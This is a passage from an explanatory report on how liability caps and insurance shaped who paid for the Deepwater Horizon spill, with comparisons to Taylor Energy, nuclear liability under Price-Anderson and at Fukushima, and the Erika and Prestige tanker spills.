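Transocean tried to use a much older cap, set by the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. The act generally limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus any money owed for the voyage. The limit falls as the damage to the ship increases, so an owner whose ship sinks may owe almost nothing. Congress passed the act to help American shipping companies compete with foreign owners who already had such protection. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Earth Track's *Transocean*, noted that the law predates modern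 insurance and communications.

The Deepwater Horizon, which counted as a vessel, was worth around $650 million before the accident and afterward lay in pieces about a mile below the surface. On 13 May 2010, Transocean asked a federal court in Houston to limit its liability to $26,764,083, which represented its interest in the wreck and money owed to it for the rig's work, Claims Journal reported. Transocean had insured the rig for about $560 million, according to *Owner of Gulf Oil Drilling Rig Tries To Limit Liability for Spill* (Mufson, 2010). If the court had agreed to the limit, Transocean could have collected about 21 times as much for its lost rig as the Act would have made available to claimants.

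Transocean said its insurers had required it to file the petition to keep the rest of its fleet insured. There was also a tactical reason to file. Maritime lawyers told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Act very rarely limits what an owner pays but can give the owner some control over the litigation. The petition gathered thousands of claims into a single case, which Barbier later used for his trial on fault.

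The Act could not protect Transocean from the government's main claims. In 2010 Judge Keith Ellison allowed lawsuits under the Clean Water Act, and most under the Oil Pollution Act, to go ahead, according to ABA Journal's *Judge Rules Maritime Law Doesn’t Shield Transocean from Most Environmental Suits*. The limit could still have applied to claims under maritime law, including those for the eleven deaths.

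Barbier refused to apply it even there. An owner loses the limit if the fault that caused the harm was within its "privity or knowledge", which for a company includes what its managing officers should have known. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), he identified three such faults:

- Transocean knew that its crews lacked training in the use of diverters, which can send oil and gas overboard during a blowout, and the crew failed to do so;
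- it had not properly maintained the blowout preventer;
- the rig's captain was too slow to activate the emergency system that would have disconnected the rig from the well.

Barbier thought a working blowout preventer or a captain who acted faster would probably have saved the rig and prevented the spill, although neither would have stopped the first explosions. He considered these failures ordinary negligence. A shipowner can lose the 1851 Act's limit on liability without being grossly negligent, if the fault can be traced to its management. The owner of the ship that destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 has invoked the same Act.

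### How contracts moved the cost to BP

Transocean also had a contract that protected it far better than the Act did. In 1998, predecessors of BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean would pay for pollution that began on or above the surface of the water, such as fuel leaking from the rig. BP would pay for other pollution from the drilling, including oil from the well, even if Transocean's negligence had caused it. Drilling contracts often contain such promises, which are called indemnities.

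After the blowout, BP argued that its promise to indemnify Transocean covered only ordinary negligence. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012), Judge Barbier held that BP had to cover compensation claims against Transocean over oil from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. He saw no conflict with public policy, because such an indemnity changes who pays the victims without reducing what they can recover.

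The judge ruled that BP did not have to cover punitive damages or Clean Water Act penalties, since a company that can pass its punishment to someone else has little reason to behave better. Five days later he reached a similar decision about Halliburton's contract, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* (2012).

These contracts weaken a contractor's financial incentive to take care. Barbier later assigned Transocean 30% of the fault, but BP had to bear nearly all the compensation Transocean might otherwise have owed. Transocean still risked fines and the loss of its crew, rig and reputation. If BP had gone bankrupt, Transocean would also have had to pay claimants itself and then seek reimbursement alongside BP's other creditors.

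### What the other companies paid

Five of the other companies involved paid about $8 billion between them, roughly an eighth of BP's $65 billion. The federal payments in the table are those the EPA lists.

| Company | Role | Paid to BP | Federal penalties and settlements | Paid to settle private claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anadarko | 25% of the well | $4 billion | $159.5 million | None |
| MOEX | 10% of the well | About $1.1 billion | $90 million | None |
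| Transocean | Owned the rig | None | $1.4 billion | $212 million |
| Halliburton | Cemented the well | None | None listed | About $1.03 billion |
| Weatherford | Supplied equipment | $75 million | None listed | None |

Transocean paid about $1.6 billion in total, some 60 times the liability limit it had asked for. Most of that was punitive, and Transocean could not pass it on to BP under their contract.

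Anadarko's settlement with BP was a good bargain. BP had sent it about $6.1 billion in invoices for its share of the costs, according to International Business Times' *Andarko, BP Sign $4 B Settlement Deal On Gulf of Mexico Spill*, and Anadarko had accused BP of gross negligence. In October 2011 BP (2011) announced that Anadarko would pay $4 billion, give up its share of the lease and drop the accusation. In return BP cancelled the invoices and agreed to cover Anadarko's liability for damages under the Oil Pollution Act, though not fines or punitive damages. A quarter of the eventual cost, $67.3 billion before other companies' contributions, would have been nearly $17 billion. But Anadarko's protection depended on BP's survival, because claimants could still have pursued Anadarko if BP had been unable to cover those damages.

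MOEX had settled that May. Claims Journal's *BP Gets $4 Billion from Anadarko for Oil Spill Costs* (2011) reported that the money came from Mitsui, the Japanese trading company behind MOEX. Weatherford's payment, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *BP settlement*, went into BP's claims fund.

Halliburton paid private claimants almost five times as much as Transocean, although Barbier assigned Transocean ten times as much fault. Timing probably explains the difference. Halliburton filed its settlement on 2 September 2014, when it still faced the possibility of punitive damages that BP would not have to cover. Two days later, Barbier ruled that neither contractor had been grossly negligent or owed punitive damages. Transocean settled after that decision, when claimants had much less to bargain with.

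The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana divided the money from both contractors between two groups (*Order and Reasons*, 2017). About $904 million went to people who might have been able to claim punitive damages under maritime law, including commercial fishermen and owners of waterfront property. The other $338 million settled BP's claims against the contractors, which it had transferred to private claimants in the 2012 settlement.

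### Taylor Energy

Taylor Energy was a small independent producer based in New Orleans. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan caused an underwater mudslide that destroyed one of its platforms in the Gulf and damaged the connected wells, which began to leak. The response was still under way when the U.S. Coast Guard reported to Congress in 2020. By then Taylor said more than $350 million had been spent.

In 2008, Taylor sold its oil and gas business and, under an agreement with the Interior Department, placed about $666 million in a trust to pay for plugging the wells and clearing the site. It plugged nine wells, but many others remained buried in mud. Taylor later asked the Fund to reimburse it, arguing that the hurricane had been an act of God. The Coast Guard refused, and Taylor sued.

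The Department of Justice announced a settlement in December 2021, and a court approved it in 2022. Taylor handed over the $432 million left in the trust and agreed to pay about $43 million more, including about $15 million as a civil penalty, $12 million for the Coast Guard's clean-up costs and $16 million for harm to natural resources. Taylor also dropped its lawsuits against the government.

The $16 million payment for natural resources was far below the cap on damages, so the cap did not reduce it. The company had sold its business years earlier and probably had little more to pay.

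Taylor had estimated the leak at only a few gallons a day, but a 2019 study by federal and university scientists estimated 9 to 108 barrels a day. The remaining wells are difficult to reach, and $432 million may not be enough to plug them. If it isn't, taxpayers will probably have to pay the difference.

Under the same law, a smaller operator at Macondo would have owed the whole cost of the clean-up and would probably have lost its cap because of the failed cement. But most of the compensation people on the Gulf coast received depended on BP having the money. At Taylor's site, the government secured hundreds of millions of dollars because the leak was slow and the company still had a business to sell four years after the accident. A blowout that costs $35 million a day leaves no time for that, so a government that wants to rely on the operator's money has to secure it before drilling starts.

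## Did offshore drilling need the cap to stay insured?

Insurance is the usual way to guarantee, before drilling starts, that an operator can pay its liabilities. In 2010, an operator could buy more than $1 billion of liability cover for a single well, at least 16 times the $75 million cap. The oil industry's main defence of the cap was that insurers could not cover much more than that $75 million. The industry was right that nobody could buy $10 billion of cover, the limit in the Menendez bill. Congress never passed that bill or any of its rivals, and the cap has since risen only with inflation, so the effect of a much higher cap on drilling remains untested.

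### What the market could supply in 2010

The most detailed figures came from Ron Baron of Willis, a broker that arranges insurance for energy companies. Baron (2010), in *Energy Insurance Market Capacity for Third Party Pollution Liability*, told senators how much insurers would normally commit to a single risk off the US coast. The table also includes the cover available to members of Oil Insurance Limited, a Bermuda mutual insurer through which oil companies share losses.

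| Cover | What it pays for | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property, including some pollution | $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Control of well | Regaining control of a well, redrilling it and cleaning up | $600 million to $750 million |
| Financial responsibility certificate | Claims under the Oil Pollution Act, up to the amount regulators require | $200 million |
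| Oil Insurance Limited | Property damage, control of a well and sudden pollution | $250 million |

A company that bought as much as it could of the first two would have had about $2.25 billion, less than a sixth of what BP spent on clean-up alone. Some of that would have gone on the well. A control-of-well policy has one limit for everything it covers. King (2010), in *Liability and Financial Responsibility Issues Related to Offshore Oil Production*, pointed out that an operator would have to pay for stopping the blowout first and use whatever was left for the clean-up.

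The liability policy was also narrower than its limit suggests. The standard form that Baron described covered pollution only if the company noticed the leak within seven days and told the insurer within forty. It paid for injury, property damage and some loss of use. Bookings that a hotel lost because of oil on somebody else's beach do not obviously fit any of these categories, although the Oil Pollution Act makes the spiller pay for such losses.

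Partners in a well could not get round the limit by each buying a policy. Insurers normally scale a policy to the company's share of the well, so a company with a $400 million policy and a half share has only $200 million of cover. If BP, Anadarko and MOEX, with shares of 65%, 25% and 10%, had each bought a $1.5 billion policy, their combined cover would still have been $1.5 billion. Yet they were jointly liable, so Anadarko could have faced the full bill with only $375 million of cover.

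In 2019 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the scaling clause in Anadarko's policy reduced its cover for damages owed to others but not for its legal defence, according to Covington's *In Its Latest Deepwater Horizon Ruling, the Texas Supreme Court Clarifies the* (2019).

Ships were easier to insure than offshore wells because a ship can spill no more oil than it carries, whereas nobody knows beforehand how much will escape from a well. At a hearing on 9 June 2010, Charles Anderson of the marine insurer Skuld described how ships were insured (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act*, 2010). Thirteen mutual associations insured more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, with up to $1 billion of pollution cover for each ship. Each association paid the first $8 million of a claim, and the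 group shared anything larger and bought insurance of its own against it. The associations did not offer this mutual cover to offshore wells.

### Who was insured at Macondo

BP bought no outside insurance for the well, but it had a captive insurer, Jupiter, which it owned and used to cover itself. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute told the House committee that Jupiter had $6 billion of capital on the day of the blowout but mostly covered damage to BP's own property. He said BP's earning power was in effect its insurance policy for liability. BP's two partners had bought insurance, and King estimated their insurers' exposure to pollution and clean-up costs at about $1.4 billion.

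The company with the largest share of the well had chosen not to buy insurance, so it did not need a cap to stay insured. That was a reasonable choice for a company whose operations brought in about $30 billion a year, but a smaller operator could not have done the same.

After the spill, BP tried to claim on Transocean's insurance, with about $750 million at stake. Their drilling contract required Transocean to add BP to its policies as an "additional insured", a company protected by a policy that another company bought. BP argued that the policies covered it for the oil from the well. Transocean and its insurers had a strong reply, because the same contract made BP responsible for that oil.

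The courts took more than three years to settle the matter. In November 2011 the district court ruled against BP because Transocean had never assumed the risk of underwater pollution. The Fifth Circuit reversed, reasoning that only the wording of the policies counted. It then withdrew its opinion and asked the Texas Supreme Court whether the policies incorporated the terms of the drilling contract (Simpson Thacher, *In Deepwater Horizon Case, Texas Supreme Court Rules That BP's Additional Insured*, 2015).

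Part of the argument was over a missing comma. The contract made an exception for workers' compensation policies and then referred to liabilities that Transocean had assumed. BP argued that, without a comma between the two, the reference to assumed liabilities limited only the exception. On 13 February 2015, the Texas court read the clause as if the comma were there. BP was therefore insured only for the liabilities that Transocean had assumed "and no others", as quoted in Quarles & Brady's *Additional Insured Coverage May Be Limited By Terms of Underlying Contracts*. Courthouse News reported that the vote was 8–1.

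The ruling cost BP little more than 1% of its $65 billion bill. It matters more to a small operator that hopes to rely on a contractor's insurance policies, because those policies may exclude the risk the operator has agreed to bear.

### The fight in Congress

Senator Murkowski's objection had already prevented quick passage of Senator Menendez's bill to raise the cap to $10 billion. On 18 May, a co-sponsor argued in the Senate that BP should pay rather than taxpayers, since it had made $6.1 billion in profit in the first three months of the year (Congressional Record, 2010). That was a good answer to anyone worried about BP, but it did not address Murkowski's concern about companies that earned far less.

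On 9 June, Menendez introduced a second bill, with 24 co-sponsors, to abolish the limit. The same day, committees in both chambers heard from insurers, the industry and its critics.

Hartwig gave the House committee the best case against a $10 billion limit. Energy insurers worldwide collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums, he said, so one loss at the proposed limit would have used up more than three years of the whole market's premiums. He also objected to making the new limit retroactive. If Congress could raise the limit after an accident once, it could do so again, and insurers could never be sure what they had agreed to cover.

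King also noted that the Act lets claimants go directly to the insurer that has guaranteed a company's financial responsibility, whether or not the company was careless. Insurers said this made them offer less coverage, because they could not rely on their usual policy conditions to limit what they paid. Baron's figures give some support to the broader point that American law deterred insurers. The market could in theory supply about $2.4 billion for liability risks outside US jurisdiction, compared with $1.9 billion for those within it.

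Jack Gerard, head of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, made much larger claims. He told the committee that a $10 billion limit would drive all small and medium-sized companies, and most of the majors, out of the Gulf and put about 145,000 jobs at risk. The industry supported an estimated 170,000 jobs in the Gulf, and the companies that could insure themselves for $10 billion produced about 15% of its oil and gas. Gerard counted the other 85% of the jobs as at risk. That would be right only if every other company left and nobody took over its wells, which is hard to believe because the fields were already making money.

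Gerard also assumed that companies would have to prove they could pay the full $10 billion, but a higher cap did not have to include that requirement. His more modest estimate is easier to believe. He cited the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which had found that a 10% rise in development costs could make seven existing discoveries unprofitable and put $7.6 billion of future government revenue at risk.

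The economist Michael Greenstone told the same committee that any jobs lost by raising the cap would be at risky sites that were worth drilling only because of it. He thought the effect on petrol prices would be negligible, since the United States was a small producer in a world market. But he wanted any increase to come with proof of insurance or a bond, because companies might otherwise reorganise so that the part that drilled held few assets. He suggested raising the limit for existing wells over several years.

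Neither side had tested its predictions. Gerard based his job losses on an assumption about who would leave, and Greenstone relied on economic theory to argue that only bad wells would close. The insurers' figures on how much cover they could sell were the firmest evidence anyone offered, and they weaken the case for both extremes. They show that insurers could not have supplied $10 billion of compulsory cover in 2010, but that Congress could have raised the cap tenfold, to $750 million, and still kept it well below what a company that could afford the premium could buy.

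#### How the bills failed

On 17 June a supporter asked the Senate to pass the unlimited-liability bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to the Congressional Record, the supporter called a measure confined to the BP spill "constitutionally infirm" and argued that a rule good enough for this accident was good enough for any other. The bill went no further, and Congress' *Big Oil Bailout Prevention Unlimited Liability Act of 2010* (2010) lists its last major action as referral to committee on the day Menendez introduced it.

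The Senate environment committee approved a bill that removed the cap and applied to BP retroactively. Insurance Times' *Despite “uninsurable” objections, US moves to scrap limit* reports that the American Petroleum Institute responded with a letter in which Lloyd & Partners, a firm in the London insurance market, warned that "any significant increase" in liability would force companies to insure themselves. None of the bills to raise or abolish the cap had become law when that Congress ended in January 2011.

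BP had weakened the case for acting quickly. By then it had put money into the $20 billion fund and waived its liability cap, so people on the Gulf coast did not have to wait for Congress before being paid.

#### The Oil Spill Commission

The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama had appointed to investigate the disaster, reported in the same month. It recommended that Congress "significantly increase" both the cap and the amount that companies must prove they can pay, but named no figure for either. It warned that the next company might not waive its cap as BP had, and that a company with less money might go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages.

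On small operators the commission tried to split the difference. A company that could drill safely and pay for a large spill should be able to stay, whatever its size. A company that could not do so should not be allowed to leave others with the cost. It offered three ways to keep competent small companies in the Gulf:

- a mutual insurance pool, with higher premiums for companies that posed more risk;
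- a gradual increase in the cap and the insurance requirement, so that insurers had time to adjust;
- partnerships with larger companies, which were already common.

The second of these depends on the commission's prediction that higher requirements would "almost certainly" lead insurers to offer more cover over time. There was some sign of this within weeks of the blowout, when Baron told senators that higher prices had led some insurers to consider offering more. One was quoting an extra $500 million or $1 billion of liability cover, though his estimate of what the market could theoretically supply already included part of that. Hartwig said the same day that higher prices had not yet drawn in much new capital. King thought that catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, might eventually cover some of the shortfall.

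Congress acted on only one of the commission's recommendations about compensation for victims. It raised the Fund's limit for a single spill, which took nearly twelve years.

### A cap that follows prices

The cap rose without a new law because the Act had always required the President to adjust it for inflation. Regulators made the first adjustment in 2014.

| Year | Cap on damages from an offshore facility |
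|---|---|
| 1990 | $75 million |
| 2014 | $133.65 million |
| 2018 | $137.66 million |
| 2023 | $167.81 million |

The Federal Register's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* explains the latest increase. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which manages offshore leases, compares the consumer price index with its level at the last adjustment and raises the cap if prices have gone up by at least 3%. Between 2016 and 2022 the index rose from 240.007 to 292.655, or 21.9%, so the new cap was

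$137.6595 million × 1.219 = $167.8069 million.

The bureau must review the cap within three years of each adjustment, so the next review was due by spring 2026.

These increases have not made the cap stricter than it was in 1990. The 2014 adjustment roughly restored the real value Congress chose that year, and later adjustments have maintained it. The 2023 increase, about $30 million, was less than the average daily cost of BP's response to the spill.

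The bureau expected the 2023 increase to have no significant adverse effect on competition, employment or investment. That finding is standard for a small rule and does not indicate what effect a cap of several billion dollars would have.

### Proof that a company can pay

Raising the cap does not by itself require a company to hold any more insurance. That is the job of the financial responsibility rules, which work from the largest spill that a facility might cause. King set out the amounts for federal waters:

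| Worst-case spill | Amount the company must be able to pay |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 barrels | Exempt |
| Up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| 35,001 to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| 70,001 to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
| More than 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

In state waters, the minimum is $10 million. A company can meet the requirement with insurance, a bond, a guarantee, a letter of credit or evidence that it is financially strong enough to insure itself.

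The most a company must show it can pay is $150 million, and that amount has not kept up with the cap on damages. In 2010 it was twice the cap, which left something for the clean-up. Since 2023 the cap has been higher than $150 million, so a company can satisfy the rule without showing that it could pay even its capped damages. Clean-up costs have no cap, and BP's were 95 times the $150 million.

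A certificate from an insurer also transfers less risk than it appears to. Baron told senators that the operator typically promises to repay the insurer for any claims. The insurer therefore loses money only if the operator cannot repay. The certificate protects claimants, up to its amount, if the operator goes bankrupt, but it does little to spread the cost of an accident while the operator is solvent. This arrangement may explain why the market for certificates was so much smaller than the market for ordinary liability cover. A $200 million maximum left only $50 million above the existing requirement.

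The bureau proposed revisions to the paperwork in May 2026 and invited comments until 14 July. According to PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Firms Must Update Spill Cleanup Financial Proofs* (2026), a guarantor would be liable only for incidents that happen while its guarantee is in force. The rule is sensible for a blowout, which has an obvious starting date, but it could cause disputes over a slow leak, because two insurers might each argue that the leak began while the other's guarantee was in force.

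A separate federal proposal of March 2026 deals with guarantees for decommissioning, the work of plugging old wells and removing platforms. These guarantees are meant to pay for work that every operator knows it will eventually have to do, not to compensate anyone for a spill.

### The $315 million estimate

In 2026 the Coast Guard estimated that a limit of $315 million, nearly twice the present cap, would divide damages equally between the company and the Fund. For a single spill, that implies total damages of $630 million. Under the present cap the company would pay about $168 million of this, or 27%, and leave the other $462 million to the Fund.

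BP's damages came to as much as $45.5 billion, about 72 times the estimate. The estimate must therefore describe a far smaller spill than Macondo or leave out most of what BP paid to claimants. Either way, it shows how to share the cost of a serious accident when the Fund can afford its share. Splitting BP's damages equally would require a liability limit of almost $23 billion and the same amount from the Fund, which by law can spend only $1.5 billion on one spill. Even if none of that $1.5 billion went on clean-up, the Fund could not cover half the damages once they passed $3 billion.

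Half is also an arbitrary share. In economic theory, a company should bear all of the harm it causes if the aim is to make it take the right amount of care. For keeping small companies insured, what matters is how much cover they can buy and at what price, and $315 million was well within what insurers were selling in 2010.

### What happened after everyone had seen the cap fail

BP's bill gave every other operator and insurer a reason to stop relying on the cap. If the insurance market had depended on the cap, insurers should have withdrawn or reduced their liability cover once they saw how little the cap had limited BP's costs.

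Insurers mostly charged more in the first months after the accident. Hartwig reported in June 2010 that insurance for drillers in the Gulf had gone up by 15% to 50%, and that a company could still typically buy about $1 billion of liability cover, the same as before the accident. Baron had seen insurers pull back at first. Collins reported in *Energy market changes after spill* (2010) that by September liability rates had risen by as much as 100%, and some insurers had cut the offshore property cover they would offer for a single risk by up to a third. That cover is for rigs and platforms, so it is unrelated to a cap on damages to other people. Insurers had just faced the loss of a rig insured for $560 million.

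Insurers had also taken a large loss overall. Collins cited an estimate of $4 billion to $6 billion from the consultancy Towers Watson, more than a year's premiums for the entire energy market on Hartwig's figures. Hartwig told the House committee that the explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, had produced about $3.6 billion of insured losses more than twenty years earlier, and insurers had kept covering platforms afterward.

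This is evidence that the insurance market could survive a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about whether the market needed the cap. Each policy limited what the insurer would pay, whether or not BP waived its statutory limit, and insurance did not cover most of BP's costs. The accident did give insurers good reason to think that a claim for the full amount of a policy was more likely than before.

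The financial responsibility requirements for small operators also stayed the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster* described supporters' concern that these operators and their investors would be unable to meet much higher requirements. A small company could go on drilling with proof that it could pay $150 million, and somebody else would bear anything it owed beyond its assets and insurance.

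For the same reason, later figures for Gulf drilling could not settle the argument on their own. Oil prices, the government's temporary halt to deepwater drilling in 2010 and new safety rules all affected how many wells companies drilled. A fair test would require Congress to raise the amount that operators must prove they can pay, perhaps in steps as the commission suggested. Researchers could then see which companies left and how much more coverage insurers would sell.

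## Have caps held after disasters in other industries?

Nuclear operators and shipowners had liability limits before offshore drillers did. In five well-documented accidents in those industries, no court held the company to a cap smaller than the loss. The damage at Three Mile Island stayed below the limit. Japanese law set no limit for the Fukushima plant, and the state had to advance nearly all of the compensation. After two tanker spills, courts in France and Spain awarded damages above the limits in an international treaty. The owner of the ship that destroyed a bridge in Baltimore settled for about fifty times the limit it had requested.

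### Price-Anderson and Three Mile Island

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calls the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry, which still considers them necessary for building new reactors. US commercial reactors have always operated under the Act, so nobody can check from experience whether companies would build them without the limits.

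A reactor's owner must accept all liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must waive most of its legal defences. Compensation comes from two layers of insurance. The first is the largest policy that private insurers will sell for each site, currently $500 million. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

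If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide

$500 million + 95 × $158 million = $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the owners' payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability stops there. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay for the rest, and the Act does not specify a source of funding.

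This industry pool, which Ramseur suggested as a model for oil, spreads the cost very widely. A company whose only reactor melted down would contribute the same $158 million as the owner of any other reactor, or about 1% of the total. It would also lose the reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful regardless of its legal liability.

The Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability for nuclear accidents is firmer than the one in the Oil Pollution Act because it has no exception for gross negligence or for breaking a safety rule. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, rejecting the argument that it denied victims of nuclear accidents equal protection by treating them differently from victims of other industrial accidents.

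The largest set of claims under the Act followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Private insurers provided the first layer of coverage, $140 million. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last litigation ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of that layer. The NRC also feared that an owner might not be able to afford to clean up its own site after an accident, and it now requires $1.06 billion of separate insurance for cleanup.

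No US nuclear accident has caused public damage above the first layer, so the owners have never had to contribute to the second. The NRC describes the second layer as containing about $15 billion, but the owners would pay that money only after an accident, and at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. That would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. A federal court would have to approve a plan for whom to pay first once claims passed 15% of the money.

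The owners might also have to pay when they could least afford it. If a meltdown revealed a fault in a common design, regulators might close similar reactors, and some owners would lose their income just as the payments came due. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima.

Small reactors depend more directly on public money. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale Power design with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the second layer, and one private policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million, so taxpayers would provide at least $486 million, or 87%, of that total.

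### Fukushima

Japan's 1961 compensation law makes a nuclear operator strictly liable with no cap, although it exempts damage from an exceptionally grave natural disaster. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The government did not apply the exemption, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage.

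The law had required TEPCO to secure only 120 billion yen per site in advance. By July 2026 TEPCO had received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contract with the state, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). It had also received more than 11.5 trillion yen, about 61 times as much, in grants from that corporation, which the government set up after the accident.

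Japan's Board of Audit reported in November 2026 that TEPCO had paid 11.68 trillion yen in compensation by the end of March, or about $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, according to the news report *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Of this, 7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and 3.74 trillion to decontamination and storing the resulting waste. TEPCO now expects to pay 13.76 trillion yen in all, up from 12.32 trillion in August 2021, and the auditors expect the estimate to keep rising. These sums exclude the cost of dismantling the plant.

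The grants work like a very long loan without interest. The government gives the corporation bonds, which it cashes whenever TEPCO needs money to pay claims. The state then recovers the money in four ways:

- yearly contributions from all Japan's nuclear operators, which have totalled 194.6 billion yen a year since 2021, including 67.5 billion from TEPCO;
- an extra contribution from TEPCO, which varies with its finances;
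- public money set aside for storing contaminated soil and waste;
- profits from selling the corporation's TEPCO shares.

TEPCO's extra contribution has ranged from nothing for 2022, when it made a loss because of high fuel prices, to 230 billion yen for 2023. The corporation has not yet sold any shares. Under the official plan, the sale would raise 4 trillion yen at an average of 1,500 yen a share, but the average price in the year to March 2026 was 614.9 yen. The auditors calculated that the state would recover its money by the 2050 financial year if everything went to plan, but not until 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's extra contribution stayed at their recent levels.

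Even under the official plan, TEPCO's own contributions would repay only about 5.1 trillion yen, or a third, of the 15.4 trillion that the government has made available. After the planned share sales, the other nuclear operators and public money would have to cover about 6.3 trillion. Taxpayers also pay the interest on the government's borrowing, which would be about 102 billion yen a year at March 2026 rates. The auditors left this interest out of these calculations.

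The government took on these costs without being legally liable for the accident, as Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). It supplied the money because TEPCO could not afford compensation on this scale, and because the company's collapse would have left victims unpaid and a damaged plant without an operator.

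Fukushima is good evidence that removing a liability cap does not by itself provide the money to compensate victims, but unlimited liability may still have been useful. TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily, and the company will be paying contributions for decades. Under a low cap, it might have owed nothing beyond the limit.

The same accident would also have exceeded the American limits. The Congressional Research Service calculates that Price-Anderson would provide up to $47.8 billion for a release from three reactors at one site, because the second layer would be available once for each reactor. Citing media reports, it puts the Fukushima damages at more than $90 billion. Congress would have had to decide who should bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

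### Tankers: the Erika and the Prestige

Oil tankers outside the United States mostly work under a treaty system that combines a cap with a fund. Under the Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution and must carry insurance if the ship transports more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. In return, it can limit what it owes according to the size of the ship. Since November 2003 the limit for a ship of more than 5,000 gross tons has been

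4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000),

up to a maximum of 89.77 million. The unit is the special drawing right, or SDR, which the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of currencies and which is worth roughly $1.40.

An international fund covers losses above the owner's limit, up to a total of 203 million SDR for one spill. Countries that have joined a supplementary fund can obtain up to 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for both funds. The United States similarly combines a cap with the Fund.

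The treaty makes the cap much harder to break than American law does. An owner loses it only by intending the damage, or by acting recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. Breaching a safety regulation is not enough. The treaty also bars pollution claims against the crew, the ship's manager and any charterer unless they acted with the same intent or recklessness, so it shields them from liability as well as capping what the owner owes.

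#### A charterer behind the shield

The Erika, a tanker carrying heavy fuel oil for the French oil company Total, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes. Under the lower limits then in force, the owner's liability was capped at about €12.8 million, and the owner and the international fund together could pay at most about €185 million. Because claims looked likely to exceed that total, the fund at first paid claimants only half of the amounts it had assessed. From 2003 it could pay them in full, partly because the French government and Total had agreed to be paid after the other claimants.

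French prosecutors brought a criminal case, in which victims could also seek damages. In 2008 a Paris court convicted Total of careless pollution, along with RINA, the Italian society that had certified the ship, and two men connected with its owner and manager. In 2010 the appeal court upheld the convictions but decided that Total had in effect been the charterer, so the treaty protected it from paying damages. In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, reversed that part of the ruling, holding that Total had been reckless in the treaty's sense and so had lost its protection.

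The damages came to about €200 million and included compensation for harm to nature itself, whereas the treaty covers only reasonable measures to restore the environment. Total had already paid claimants about €170 million after the first judgment, without waiting for the appeals. Like BP, it was a large company that could afford the damages and was publicly linked to the disaster.

#### A judgment without a payer

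The Prestige sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 after Spanish authorities had refused it shelter and ordered it away from the coast. It spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The owner's liability limit was about €22.8 million, and the total available from the owner and the international fund was €171.5 million. Spanish courts put the losses of Spain, France and others at more than €1.4 billion, over eight times that total.

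A Spanish trial court acquitted the captain of the main charge in 2013. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted him of reckless environmental damage and ruled that the owner had lost its right to limit its liability. It also made the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club, liable for up to $1 billion, the full amount of its policy. The insurer's liability went well beyond the treaty, which lets an insurer rely on the owner's limit even after the owner has lost it.

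Spain won the case but did not collect the damages, because the owner had no substantial assets left and the insurance contract, governed by English law, obliged the insurer to pay only after the owner had paid the victims itself. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to enforce the Spanish judgment. Spain had also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the Prestige, but lost in New York in 2012. The Spanish government had compensated many of the victims from public funds.

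Governments kept the treaty system after these spills but raised its limits. They increased the maximum compensation from the owner and the main fund combined by half, from 135 million to 203 million SDR, and created the supplementary fund. Even the 750 million SDR available with the supplementary fund would not have covered all the losses that the Spanish courts recognised.

### The Baltimore bridge

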